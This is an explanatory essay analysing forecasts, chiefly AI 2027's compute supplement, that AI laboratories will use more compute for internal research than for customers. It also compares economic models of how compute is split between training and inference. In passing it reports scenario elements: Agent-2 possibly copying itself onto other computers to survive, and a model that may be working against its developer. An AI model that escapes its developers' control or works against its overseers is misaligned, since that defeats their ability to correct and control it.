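# Forecasts that AI laboratories will run their models more for their own research than for customers

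## What counts as internal and external use

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models and sell access to them. Both activities need the same specialized chips in data centers, whose capacity is usually called *compute*. A chip being used to answer a customer's question cannot help build the next model at the same time, so each laboratory has to divide its compute between its customers and its own research.

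Some forecasters expect that division to shift towards research. They reason that once AI systems can do much of the work of AI researchers, a laboratory will gain from running those systems for itself, and customers will get a smaller share of the total. One well-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) projected that customers' share of a leading laboratory's compute would fall from about a third in 2024 to about an eighth at the end of 2027. Such projections are easy to misread because a laboratory's research includes several kinds of work, and only one of them is running AI researchers.

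### One chip over a day

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights, and inference means running the trained model to produce output.

All service to customers is inference, which means running a finished model without changing its weights. A chip passes the text of a customer's request through the weights, and the model produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

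In the early afternoon, the chip runs the same model for a research agent, a program in which the model works through a long task on its own by writing code, running it, reading the results and choosing the next step. A researcher has asked the agent to find out why a training method fails on larger models. The chip does the same sort of work as in the morning, but for a different client. *Research automation* means running agents that do AI research, and in Dean's figures it includes only the inference the agents themselves use.

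By five o'clock the agent has an idea to test by training two small models and comparing them, and the chip switches to one of those training jobs. This is *experiment compute*, whether a person or an agent had the idea. An agent may write the code for a test in minutes, but the test may then occupy hundreds of chips for a week, so adding agents does not automatically produce more results. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to describe how easily one input, here research labor, can replace another, here experiment compute. When it is zero, adding agents does not help unless the lab also runs more experiments, but when it is high, plentiful labor can make up for scarce chips.

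In the evening, the chip is used for *synthetic data generation*, in which a model produces material for training other models. The model might write thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, and a grading program then discards the bad ones. Dean guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had to generate about 16 tokens for every one worth keeping.

After midnight, the laboratory uses the chip in the training run for its next model. The first stage, pre-training, adjusts the weights until the model predicts large amounts of text well. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Making the attempts is also inference, so training and inference are hard to separate.

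Real chips switch between uses less often than the one in this example. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. But some chips do switch daily. In an early 2025 overview of its system, reposted by Atlas Cloud, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described using all its server nodes for customers at the daytime peak and moving some of them to research and training at night. Anthropic likewise treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its stock-market filing, which is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

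Everything the chip did after the morning counts as *R&D compute*, which includes training runs, experiments, data generation and other research. Because R&D compute covers all this work, Denain and Wu (2026) object in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to the common division of compute into training and inference. The run that produces a named model comes after a long search, during which the company also trains models it never releases.

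### Counting chips

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can in theory perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. By this method, Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100e and Nvidia's GB200 as about two and a half. Dean starts from a measure that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each. The H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, which is 1,979 times eight, so the two conversions agree.

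OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The world had around 20 million by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

H100e is a unit of capacity, which is an imperfect guide to work done. Inference often depends less on arithmetic than on how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. Dean imagines a specialized inference chip for 2027 that equals 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in memory speed. A laboratory with many such chips could serve more users than its H100e total suggests.

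Measuring use in money can give a different split from measuring it in operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments lose chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, while a final training run keeps the hardware busier. A dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, so research can take a larger share of a laboratory's spending than of the operations its chips perform. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing an amended version of the filing, that Anthropic values its internal use of its model Claude at the *API price*, the public price customers pay per unit of text that a model reads or writes. That price includes whatever margin the company earns, so a total at API prices can't be used as a measure of cost.

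### Inside and outside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...". It draws on the International AI Safety Report, in which external deployment covers both release to the public and supply to private customers. *External deployment* therefore means running models for customers and the public, whether or not they pay. The *external share* is the fraction of a laboratory's compute used for this.

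Apollo defines internal deployment by who has access to a system, while the forecasts concern how chips are used. An Anthropic engineer who works with a version of Claude that anyone can buy is using it internally, but that version is not internally deployed under Apollo's definition, because outsiders have access too. Dean uses the same phrase in a third sense, to cover both research agents and research experiments. "Internal use" is the safer term for a laboratory's use of chips for its own work, whether the models are released or unreleased.

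### Four claims

The sentence "laboratories will use AI more for themselves than for customers" can mean any of the following:

- (a) R&D compute exceeds the compute that serves customers.
- (b) Internal workloads other than training runs exceed the compute that serves customers.
- (c) Internal inference, including synthetic data generation, exceeds customer inference.
- (d) Inference for research agents alone exceeds customer inference.

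A hypothetical laboratory has 100 identical chips, 30 of which serve customers. The table divides the other 70 into groups and lists the claims under which each group counts as internal.

| Internal use | Chips | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 35 | 35 | – | – | – |
| Experiments | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | – |
| Synthetic data generation | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Research agents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
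| Internal total | 70 | 70 | 35 | 17 | 5 |
| Customers, for comparison | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Does the claim hold? | | yes | yes | no | no |

This laboratory uses 70% of its compute internally, but its customers consume six times as much inference as its research agents. The agents would have to use 31 chips instead of 5 for (d) to come true with customer service unchanged.

Each internal total contains the next one, so (d) implies (c), (c) implies (b), and (b) implies (a), but the reverse implications don't hold. A laboratory could satisfy (a) by training large models, without using any research agents. By Epoch AI's estimate of its spending, OpenAI already satisfied (a) in 2024, when research automation used about 1% of its compute by Dean's estimate. AI 2027 describes automated researchers, but (d) never comes true in its scenario.

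Agents can be important even where (d) is false. In the invented laboratory, the agents on 5 chips might design all the experiments that run on the other 18 and write the programs that generate the training data. Most of the research would then be automated, though research automation would still use only a twentieth of the compute.

Whether the middle claims hold can also depend on how work is classified. If 15 of the 35 training chips produce attempts for reinforcement learning, counting those attempts as inference makes the comparison in claim (c) 32 internal chips against 30. The claim now holds, although nothing in the laboratory has changed. The chain of implications above assumes that such attempts count as training. The work of an agent that generates training data is similarly hard to classify. Rai's list of what Claude does inside Anthropic includes running experiments, generating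 and processing training data, automating evaluations and reviewing code, and some of that could count as either research automation or synthetic data.

A laboratory's external share also depends on whether the chips its cloud partners use to serve its models are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate for OpenAI, and these could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI does include the chips on which Anthropic's partners serve Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. Adding 25 partner chips to the invented laboratory raises its external share from 30% to 44%, or 55 chips out of 125. Claim (a) still holds, with 70 chips against 55, but claim (b) fails, with 35 against 55.

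Other cases are harder to classify. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that also use AI chips to choose advertisements, and Epoch AI tries to exclude that work but admits that the boundary is unclear. Anthropic's sales and operations staff also use Claude, which is internal use but not research. Dean gives a separate row to monitoring, in which one model checks the inputs and outputs of another, for customers and later also for research agents.

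Published figures are mostly too coarse for these distinctions. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's research and development costs combine training, research and internal use. Epoch AI merges OpenAI's "training" and "research" spending because nobody outside the company knows where it draws the line between them. Figures like these are enough to test (a), but not to settle (b), (c) or (d) without further estimates.

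### Share and amount

A falling external share does not mean that customers get less. If a laboratory has total compute *T* and external share *s*, its customers use *s* × *T*. Between an earlier date 0 and a later date 1, customer compute grows by the factor

(*s*₁ / *s*₀) × (*T*₁ / *T*₀),

which is above one whenever the total grows faster than the share shrinks. If the share halves, the total only has to more than double. Let the invented laboratory expand from 100 chips to 1,000 while its external share drops from 30% to 15%. Customers go from 30 chips to 150, a fivefold increase, and internal use goes from 70 to 850.

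In Dean's projection, the chips that serve customers increase from 75,000 H100s in 2024 to 2 million in 2027, while their share declines. Something similar has happened at Anthropic. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, its cost of serving customers rose about 2.3-fold and its revenue 14-fold, while serving fell from at most 44% of compute costs to 27%, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Chip counts can understate the growth in service. If better software lets each chip handle three times as many requests, the 150 chips in the example do fifteen times the work of the original 30.

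Growth in service does not prove that customers get all they want. Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. A laboratory can serve more customers every year while still turning some away to protect its research.

The share of compute a laboratory uses internally is also separate from which models it keeps internal. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and some to stay there for as long as they are used. In Dean's forecast, laboratories delay their best releases in 2027. Neither pattern requires much internal compute. Suppose the invented laboratory used 60 of its 100 chips to serve customers, then finished a new model and ran it on 5 chips during several months of testing, with access limited to its staff and their agents. All use of its best model would be internal, but most of its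 compute would still serve the public on older models.

This can happen because customers vastly outnumber employees, and because an older, cheaper model is good enough for many customer requests. Dean guessed that about 1,000 H100s covered early access for OpenAI's staff in 2024, compared with the 75,000 that served customers. The opposite is also possible. A laboratory could release each model on the day it was ready and run most of the copies for its own research agents. Then (d) would hold without any internal deployment in Apollo's sense.

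## How AI 2027 divides a laboratory's compute

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over most of its AI research during 2027. To estimate how many AI researchers such a company could run, Dean worked out how many AI chips the world would have, how many of them the leading company would use, and how it would divide them between research and customers. That division determines which of claims (a) to (d) come true. If customers' share shrinks, they may still get as many chips as before, provided the company's total grows enough.

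### How many chips the company has

Dean put the world's stock of AI chips at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and expected it to reach 100 million by the end of 2027. He got this growth rate, about 2.25 times a year, by multiplying two trends. Each year, chips become about 1.35 times as powerful per unit of area, and manufacturers produce about 1.65 times as much chip area.

Dean did not expect silicon to run short. In 2023, AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. The scarcer inputs are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor closely to its memory. Dean expected suppliers to double their raw capacity for both each year, then lowered this to an annual growth factor of 1.65 because newer designs are harder to make.

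He used OpenAI to estimate the leading company's share. He inferred from its reported costs that it rented an average of about 250,000 H100s in 2024 and 460,000 by the end of that year, or about 5% of the world's stock. He expected the leader to have about 20% at the end of 2027. With four times the share of a stock ten times larger, the company would have roughly forty times as many chips.

One company's share can quadruple only if other shares shrink. In Dean's projection, the share of smaller American users falls from 23% to 11% and that of users in the rest of the world from 18% to 11%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives some support to this shift, since it finds that the top laboratories probably use less than half of all AI compute today but may use a much larger part within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on the total production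 of chips. In Dean's numbers, the company's growth would slow from 3.4-fold a year to the world's 2.25-fold. This would reduce how much the company could cut customers' share of its compute in a year without taking any chips away from them, from 70% to about 55%.

### The usage table

Dean described his estimates of the chip stock and the leader's share as uncertain but informed. He called the division of the company's compute "a best guess not an informed forecast". AI 2027's *Research* page presents the supplement mainly as support for two other predictions: that companies will train models with 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and that they will run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants internally.

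The main rows of Dean's table are as follows.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| External deployment | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
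| Average fleet (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

Dean's figures for the fourth quarter, in the last column, apply to only one of the scenario's two endings. In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using a model that may be working against it. The figures assume that the company keeps racing, and Dean gives no matching column for the ending in which it slows down.

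Adding up the rows shows when each claim comes true. In each pair below, the internal share comes first and the customers' share second.

| Claim | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 | First true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All R&D compute | 65 : 33 | 68 : 30 | 70 : 28 | 77 : 20 | 83 : 13 | 2024 |
| (b) Internal work except training runs | 25 : 33 | 28 : 30 | 30 : 28 | 47 : 20 | 63 : 13 | 2026 |
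| (c) Research agents and synthetic data | 21 : 33 | 23 : 30 | 24 : 28 | 33 : 20 | 28 : 13 | Q1 2027 |
| (d) Research agents alone | 1 : 33 | 3 : 30 | 4 : 28 | 6 : 20 | 6 : 13 | never |

Claim (b) matches a subtotal that Dean calls "total internal". This subtotal passes external use in 2026 by only two percentage points, and the shares are too rough to establish the year of such a narrow crossing. Claim (c) comes true by a wider margin in early 2027. Its internal total then drops from 33% to 28% as experiments take up more of the laboratory's compute, but the customers' share drops faster.

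Claim (d) fails throughout, although the gap narrows. Customers use 33 times as much compute as research agents in 2024 and about twice as much at the end of 2027. Even if all monitoring counted as part of the agents' work, agents would have only 10% of the compute, against 13% for customers. The result depends on how the company divides its research compute. If it moved eight of the 35 percentage points for experiments to agents, the agents would have 14% and (d) would come true.

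The date for claim (c) depends on whether the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count as inference. Dean put post-training at half of all training compute in 2025. If half of that post-training compute went into such attempts, counting them would bring internal inference to 33% in 2025, compared with 30% for customers, and (c) would come true about two years earlier.

### A sudden shift in 2027

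Over the first three columns, the external share falls by only five points in two years, and the internal subtotal rises by the same amount. Between the 2026 average and the first quarter of 2027, the external share falls by another eight points and the subtotal rises by 17. If the earlier trend had continued steadily, customers would have had about a quarter of the compute in 2027.

The jump coincides with OpenBrain's development of a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the term for a system that can do any of the coding done by the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Dean acknowledged that his usage figures depend far more on this rapid progress than his estimates of the chip supply do.

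The columns for 2027 are therefore better read as a description of a company that has automated its coding than as a prediction for a calendar year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, but according to notes they later added to the online version of *AI 2027*, some of their median estimates were after 2027, and an update in July 2025 delayed the median by a year and a half. If the superhuman coder arrives later, the reasons for the jump will too. Claim (b) could still come true without the jump, since the slow trend from 2024 to 2026 is enough to raise the internal subtotal above external use.

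### What customers get in chips

Multiplying each share by the company's fleet gives the number of chips behind it.

| Use (H100e) | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 83,000 | 1.1 million | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Research experiments | 10,000 | 240,000 | 980,000 | 3.4 million | 5.3 million |
| Research agents | 2,500 | 160,000 | 420,000 | 720,000 | 900,000 |

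AI 2027 forecasts that the number of chips serving customers will grow to about 24 times its 2024 level. Over the same period, the number used for research agents grows 360-fold and the number used for experiments more than 500-fold, though both start very small.

The last quarter of 2027, which is part of the race ending, is the only period in the forecast when research might expand by taking chips from customers. The customers' share falls from 18% to 13% while the fleet grows from 12 million chips to 15 million, so they have about a tenth fewer chips than in the third quarter. Dean rounded his figures enough that the drop may not mean much.

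Customers would use about a sixth of the chips in 2027 but bring in enough revenue to pay for all of them. Dean projected that the company's revenue would grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, and his tables put compute spending in 2027 at between $100 billion and $120 billion.

### The reasons for each row

Dean expected training runs to stay near 40% of compute through 2026 and then fall to half that share. In 2027 OpenBrain keeps post-training its 2026 model rather than starting a new large pre-training run. It uses most of its new chips for experiments and agents. This is partly for security, because spreading a training run over more data centers means copying the model's weights to more places where someone could steal them.

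Dean's evidence for the 40% in 2024 accounts for just over half of it. He describes a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, and reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Together these use 650,000 chip-months. A fleet of 250,000 chips supplies 3 million chip-months in a year, so the two jobs use about 22% of the compute, which leaves 18 percentage points unexplained. Smaller or unsuccessful runs may make up the rest, but Dean does not mention any.

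Dean gave experiments just 4% of all compute in 2024. That conflicts with the estimate, repeated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, that most of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to research and experiments. Some of the disagreement may come from drawing the line between experiments and training runs differently. The disagreement still affects the crossover dates, because moving the unexplained 18 points from training to experiments would make (b) true in 2024, with 43% against 33%.

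Dean guessed that generating synthetic data used an average of 50,000 H100s in 2024, and he expected its share of compute to rise with post-training, which uses much of this data. He wrote that the share would grow to about 30% in 2027, although in his table it peaks at 27% and ends at 22%. In the story, copies of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 fill three huge data centers in March 2027 and write training data day and night, while two more data centers update the model's weights.

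The largest increase is in experiments, from 4% to 35%, because Dean expects automation to make research labor plentiful, leaving chips for testing ideas as the bottleneck. He kept research agents at 6% because running more of them would take chips away from the tests.

In 2024 the agents' row covered only early access for OpenAI's staff. Dean checked his guess by dividing the output among 1,000 employees, which gave each about 800,000 tokens per day. He assumed that most of those tokens were the model's intermediate reasoning, which left about 16 minutes of visible output per person. He found that plausible, but the check tests only the order of magnitude and can't distinguish a share of 1% from one of 0.5%. The 1,000 H100s he assumed are only 0.4% of the fleet.

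The external share in 2024 has better support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean assumed that this tripled by the middle of the year and then quadrupled as users took up the new reasoning models, which generate far more text per answer. He also assumed that the models' input was as long as their output. These assumptions give an average of about 2 trillion tokens a day over the year, roughly what 75,000 H100s could process at a tenth of their theoretical speed.

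He had no comparable data for the later decline. He reasoned that internal uses would grow in importance and that in 2027 the company would delay releasing its best models because they would be so useful for its own research. He added that a company might first offer sensitive capabilities, such as agents for cyber defense, to selected business customers at high prices. That would also lower the external share, since a few high-paying customers need fewer chips than the general public.

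Monitoring is the smallest of the customer-related rows. Dean assumed that a monitoring model would check half of everything the other models read and write, using a tenth of the compute they use for the same amount of text. Monitoring would then take a twentieth of the compute for customers and research agents combined. This rule gives about 2% in 2024, which matches the table, but only 1% at the end of 2027, when the table has 4%.

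There is a larger inconsistency in the figures for external deployment. Dean wrote in his summary that training runs and external deployment would each get 20% of compute at the end of 2027, but his table has 13% for external deployment. The table is more likely to be right, because its column adds up to 100% with 13% and to 107% with 20%. The choice of figure doesn't change any of the four claims. But with 20%, external deployment would have 3 million of the 15 million chips, so customers would gain chips in the last quarter instead of losing them.

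### How 6% of the chips run 600,000 agents

In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute at the end of 2027 to run 600,000 copies of its best model, each writing 430 tokens a second. That is about 320 words a second, or some 30 times the scenario's figure for the speed of human thought. Dean derived these numbers from the time a chip takes to read its memory.

To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's weights and a cache, which holds the model's record of the text it has processed so far. All copies of the model on a chip can share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own cache. Adding copies therefore produces more tokens per reading of the weights, but it slows every copy down because the chip has more caches to read.

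Dean worked through an example with the specialized inference chip he imagined for 2027, which has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. He set aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for caches. A copy with 20,000 tokens of context needs about 25 gigabytes of cache, so 440 copies fit on the chip. To generate one token for every copy, the chip reads the weights and all the caches, a total of 16 terabytes, and it can do so 45 times a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

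The company could instead make each copy faster by spreading one set of weights over ten chips and running only ten copies on them. Together, the chips would read about 5.3 terabytes per token at ten times the rate, and each copy would write 1,350 tokens a second. But a thousand chips would support only 1,000 copies, so total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

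Both cases follow from one formula. If *n* chips share one set of weights, which takes up *W* terabytes and serves *b* copies, each copy writes

720*n* / (*W* + 0.025*b*)

tokens a second, as long as communication between the chips does not slow them down. For the last quarter of 2027, Dean rounded the agents' budget to 1 million H100e, which is 10,000 of the specialized chips. He expected the best model to have shrunk to 2 trillion weights by then, or 1 terabyte. He did not spell out the arrangement behind his result, but one that fits has six chips serving 360 copies. The formula gives 720 × 6 / (1 + 9), or 432 tokens a second, and 10,000 chips arranged this way run 600,000 copies.

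Research agents' share of compute is a poor guide to how much work they do. They have 6% of the compute in every quarter of 2027, but their combined output rises from 69 million tokens a second in the first quarter to 258 million in the last. Most of the growth comes from an increase in the laboratory's total compute, and the rest from smaller models. The later models are also far more capable, so token counts understate the increase in work.

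The calculation depends on a chip that nobody had built, on a model that becomes both smaller and much smarter, and on the 6%. Dean labeled this part of the supplement "uncertain but informed", although the budget he used came from the part he had called a best guess. Halving the budget would halve the number of copies running at the same speed. He also admitted that he had not fully considered communication delays between chips.

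AI 2027 gives different numbers of copies in different places. Dean's summary describes about a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would be more than twice the output in his table. The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues has 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed in March 2027 and 300,000 at about 50 times in September, where Dean's table has 300,000 and 500,000 slower ones. If a token is three quarters of a word, the story and the table imply similar total output in both months and differ mainly in how the company trades copies for speed.

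### Which models OpenBrain sells

Dean's explanation for the falling external share relies partly on delayed releases, and the main scenario shows which models the company holds back.

| Model | In use at OpenBrain | Available to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | early 2026 |
| Agent-1-mini | not described | late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | not released |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | not released; limited access for allied governments in August 2027 |
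| Agent-3-mini | not described | July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | not released |
| Agent-5 (race ending) | November 2027 | senior officials in December 2027, the public by mid-2028 |

In the first half of 2027, customers are still using the Agent-1 family while OpenBrain does its research with Agent-2 and then Agent-3. OpenBrain says it is keeping Agent-2 back because the model is dangerous, since it might be able to copy itself onto other computers and survive there. AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, and adds that the company wants to concentrate on its own research. It also says that the company sees no need to turn Agent-2 into a product while further training is still improving it quickly, and that a delay of a few months between an internal result and a release is common.

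In July, other American companies release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so OpenBrain stops waiting and releases Agent-3-mini. The model costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3 and still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that OpenBrain designed it to run efficiently so that serving it would not hold up internal work. OpenBrain therefore keeps selling during its fastest period of research, but it sells a model that needs few chips.

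Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the argument more plainly in his essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He expects companies to release few new models while AI is rapidly improving itself, because they would rather spend the resources on improving it faster. The scenario includes one major public release between the superhuman coder in March and the end of the year, which fits this prediction.

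The story is harder to reconcile with the compute table after Agent-3-mini is released. The model sets off a surge of new apps, and by October AI systems do 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. In Dean's table, the compute that the leading company uses to serve customers falls slightly in the same quarter. A model that is ten times cheaper to run could let the same chips do far more work, and other companies serve part of the demand. Dean did not calculate whether 2 million H100e would be enough.

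In the race ending, OpenBrain also releases its best model, Agent-5, to the public by the middle of 2028. Agent-5 is transforming the economy by then, which would presumably require a lot of customer inference. Dean's table stops in December 2027, so it does not show whether the external share stays at 13% or rises again once OpenBrain has a reason to sell.

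## What other models of AI progress assume about the split

Dean chose the shares in his table by judgment, so the fall in the external share is an input to his forecast. A model could derive that fall instead. It would need separate entries for customer inference and research agents, a limited supply of compute for both, and a decision-maker who divides that supply to pursue a stated goal. Readers could then change the assumptions and see whether the shift towards research still occurs.

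Several models published since 2023 have some of these parts, but none has all of them. The models in which someone chooses the split have no research agents, and those with research agents either leave out customers or cover the whole economy rather than one laboratory.

### Erdil's rule for training and inference

The simplest attempt to derive a split is Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, in which Ege Erdil argues that a laboratory should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference. He started from Altman's figure for OpenAI's output in early 2024, which came to about 36 trillion tokens a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, because training also works backwards through the model to adjust its weights. One training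 run therefore used about as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference, which is close to the yearly total.

Erdil reasoned that the match arises because laboratories can trade one kind of compute for the other. A laboratory can train a small model on more data than usual, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer. It can also train less and let the model try each problem many times. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared such methods in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. Their rule of thumb was that each method can cut one kind of compute by about a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Erdil treated the two factors as equal to keep the argument simple.

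Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it trains with ten times as much, it can cut inference to a tenth without lowering the quality of its answers. The total falls from 101 units to 20. The same reasoning works in reverse for a laboratory that uses too much compute for training, so the total is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts.

The exchange rate may not be one for one. Let *T* be training compute and *I* inference compute, and suppose that multiplying training by 10^β lets the laboratory divide inference by 10^α. Moving a distance *t* along this trade changes the total to

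10^(β*t*) *T* + 10^(−α*t*) *I*.

At the split that uses the least compute, a small shift in either direction saves nothing, so the derivative at *t* = 0 is zero. That gives β*T* = α*I*, and training's share of the total is α/(α + β). If one factor of ten in training replaces two factors of ten in inference, a laboratory with 300 units of compute should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. A laboratory that used 150 units for each could instead increase training by about 26%, cut inference by about 37%, and serve its users equally well with a total of 283 units.

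The rule still works if the estimate of the exchange rate is far off. Erdil lists methods for trading training against inference, with the largest amount of each that a method can trade. If the ratio of those two amounts is used as the exchange rate, training's share ranges from 37%, for adjusting a model's size relative to its data, to 67%, for repeated attempts that take little compute to check. For either use to be ten times the other, the exchange rate would have to exceed ten to one.

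The rule works only while laboratories still have ways to make the trade. Erdil himself thought it would most likely fail because laboratories would use up every known method of saving inference and inference would still dominate. He also left out the falling price of compute and uncertainty about demand. Villalobos and Atkinson had observed that a model's lifetime inference often takes far more compute than its training, which suggests that parity is a rough target at best.

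Later work at Epoch AI added to both sides of the argument. *Train Once, Deploy Many* includes distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, among the ways to save inference by training more. *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that although inference costs recur with every use, the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The best balance between training and inference can therefore change within a year after training ends.

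### Whether the rule covers research agents

Erdil discussed only the quality of service to users and never mentioned research agents, but his algebra doesn't depend on who reads the output. If customers and agents use the same model, *I* is the sum of their inference.

A laboratory with a one-for-one exchange rate might use 50 units of compute for training, 45 for customers and 5 for agents. If its agents then took on eleven times as much work while customer demand stayed the same, inference with the old model would need 100 units. The laboratory could reduce its total compute by training a model that needs less compute to run, and the total would be lowest at about 71 units each for training and inference. Customers would account for 45% of inference, or 32 units. Their share of the total would fall from 45% to 22.5%, even though training and inference would remain equal.

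More generally, customers' share of training and inference combined is

*c* × β/(α + β),

where *c* is their fraction of all inference. Erdil's rule determines the second factor but puts no limit on *c*. Claim (d), that research agents use more inference than customers, is a claim that *c* is below one half when those are the only two users. The rule can neither support nor refute it.

Dean's table shows that the rule does little to constrain customers' share of compute. In 2024, training runs get 40% of compute, and customers and research agents together get 34%. At the end of 2027, the figures are 20% and 19%. Training and inference stay roughly equal throughout, but customers' share falls by more than half.

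The fit is much worse if agents and customers use different models, as they do at OpenBrain in early 2027. At that point, training runs take 30% of OpenBrain's compute and research agents take 6%, a ratio of five to one. A company that wanted to do the same research with the least compute would probably train less and run its agents more, which would bring it closer to making (d) true.

But a laboratory runs research agents to find better methods, not to get a fixed amount of work done as cheaply as possible, and those methods change how much training the next model needs. Erdil's calculation holds the methods constant. It also leaves out experiment compute, the largest item in Dean's last column. A laboratory can use the rule to choose the size of the model its agents run on, but not to decide how many agents to run.

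### Davidson's model and GATE

Models of the whole economy do include a reason to use AI outside the laboratory, because the people in them want goods and services. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, which combines the quantity of computing with the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. He then used a growth model to simulate how quickly the economy would supply that increase.

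*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch AI programmed the model and put it on a website where users can change its parameters. The model covers both sides of the forecast because it tracks automation in research and development as well as in the production of goods and services. But it describes an economy, and its main output is a number of years. A user can assign more compute to research and see how the extra research would affect the speed of automation, but the result is not evidence that a laboratory would choose to move the compute. The 2023 report now carries a publisher's note that some of its content may be outdated.

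Epoch AI later built its own model, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It adopts Davidson's idea of a gap in effective compute between the start of wide automation and its completion. The main difference here is that a social planner chooses the split. This planner is an imaginary authority that controls the whole economy and tries to give a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

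The planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, other capital, hardware research and software research. It separately divides the effective compute that it already has, *C*, subject to the constraint

*D* + *C*₁ + *C*₂ + … ≤ *C*.

Here *D* is compute for training, and each numbered term is compute for running AI on one kind of economic task. (The original uses an integral over a continuous range of tasks.) Running AI on a task creates "digital workers", whose number is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute one worker needs.

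Training lets the planner automate new tasks and reduces the inference compute needed for tasks that the current model can do only with a lot of inference. If a task ideally needs a model with ten times as much training as the largest one available, each digital worker on that task needs between 10 and 100 times the minimum inference compute. If the training gap is too large, extra inference can't make up for it and people keep doing the task. The planner keeps training as long as these gains are worth more than the digital workers it could run with the same compute.

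The division between training and use is therefore an output of GATE. The planner pays for software research in money, and the equation for software progress depends only on that money and on the progress already made. None of the compute in the constraint above goes to experiments or research agents. According to a footnote, the current release does not model AI automating research that raises general productivity. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research, but this changes only how much money it invests.

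GATE does not model inference for internal research separately, and training is the only use of compute it includes that counts as internal. It therefore cannot support the forecast that labs will shift compute from serving customers to running models for their own research.

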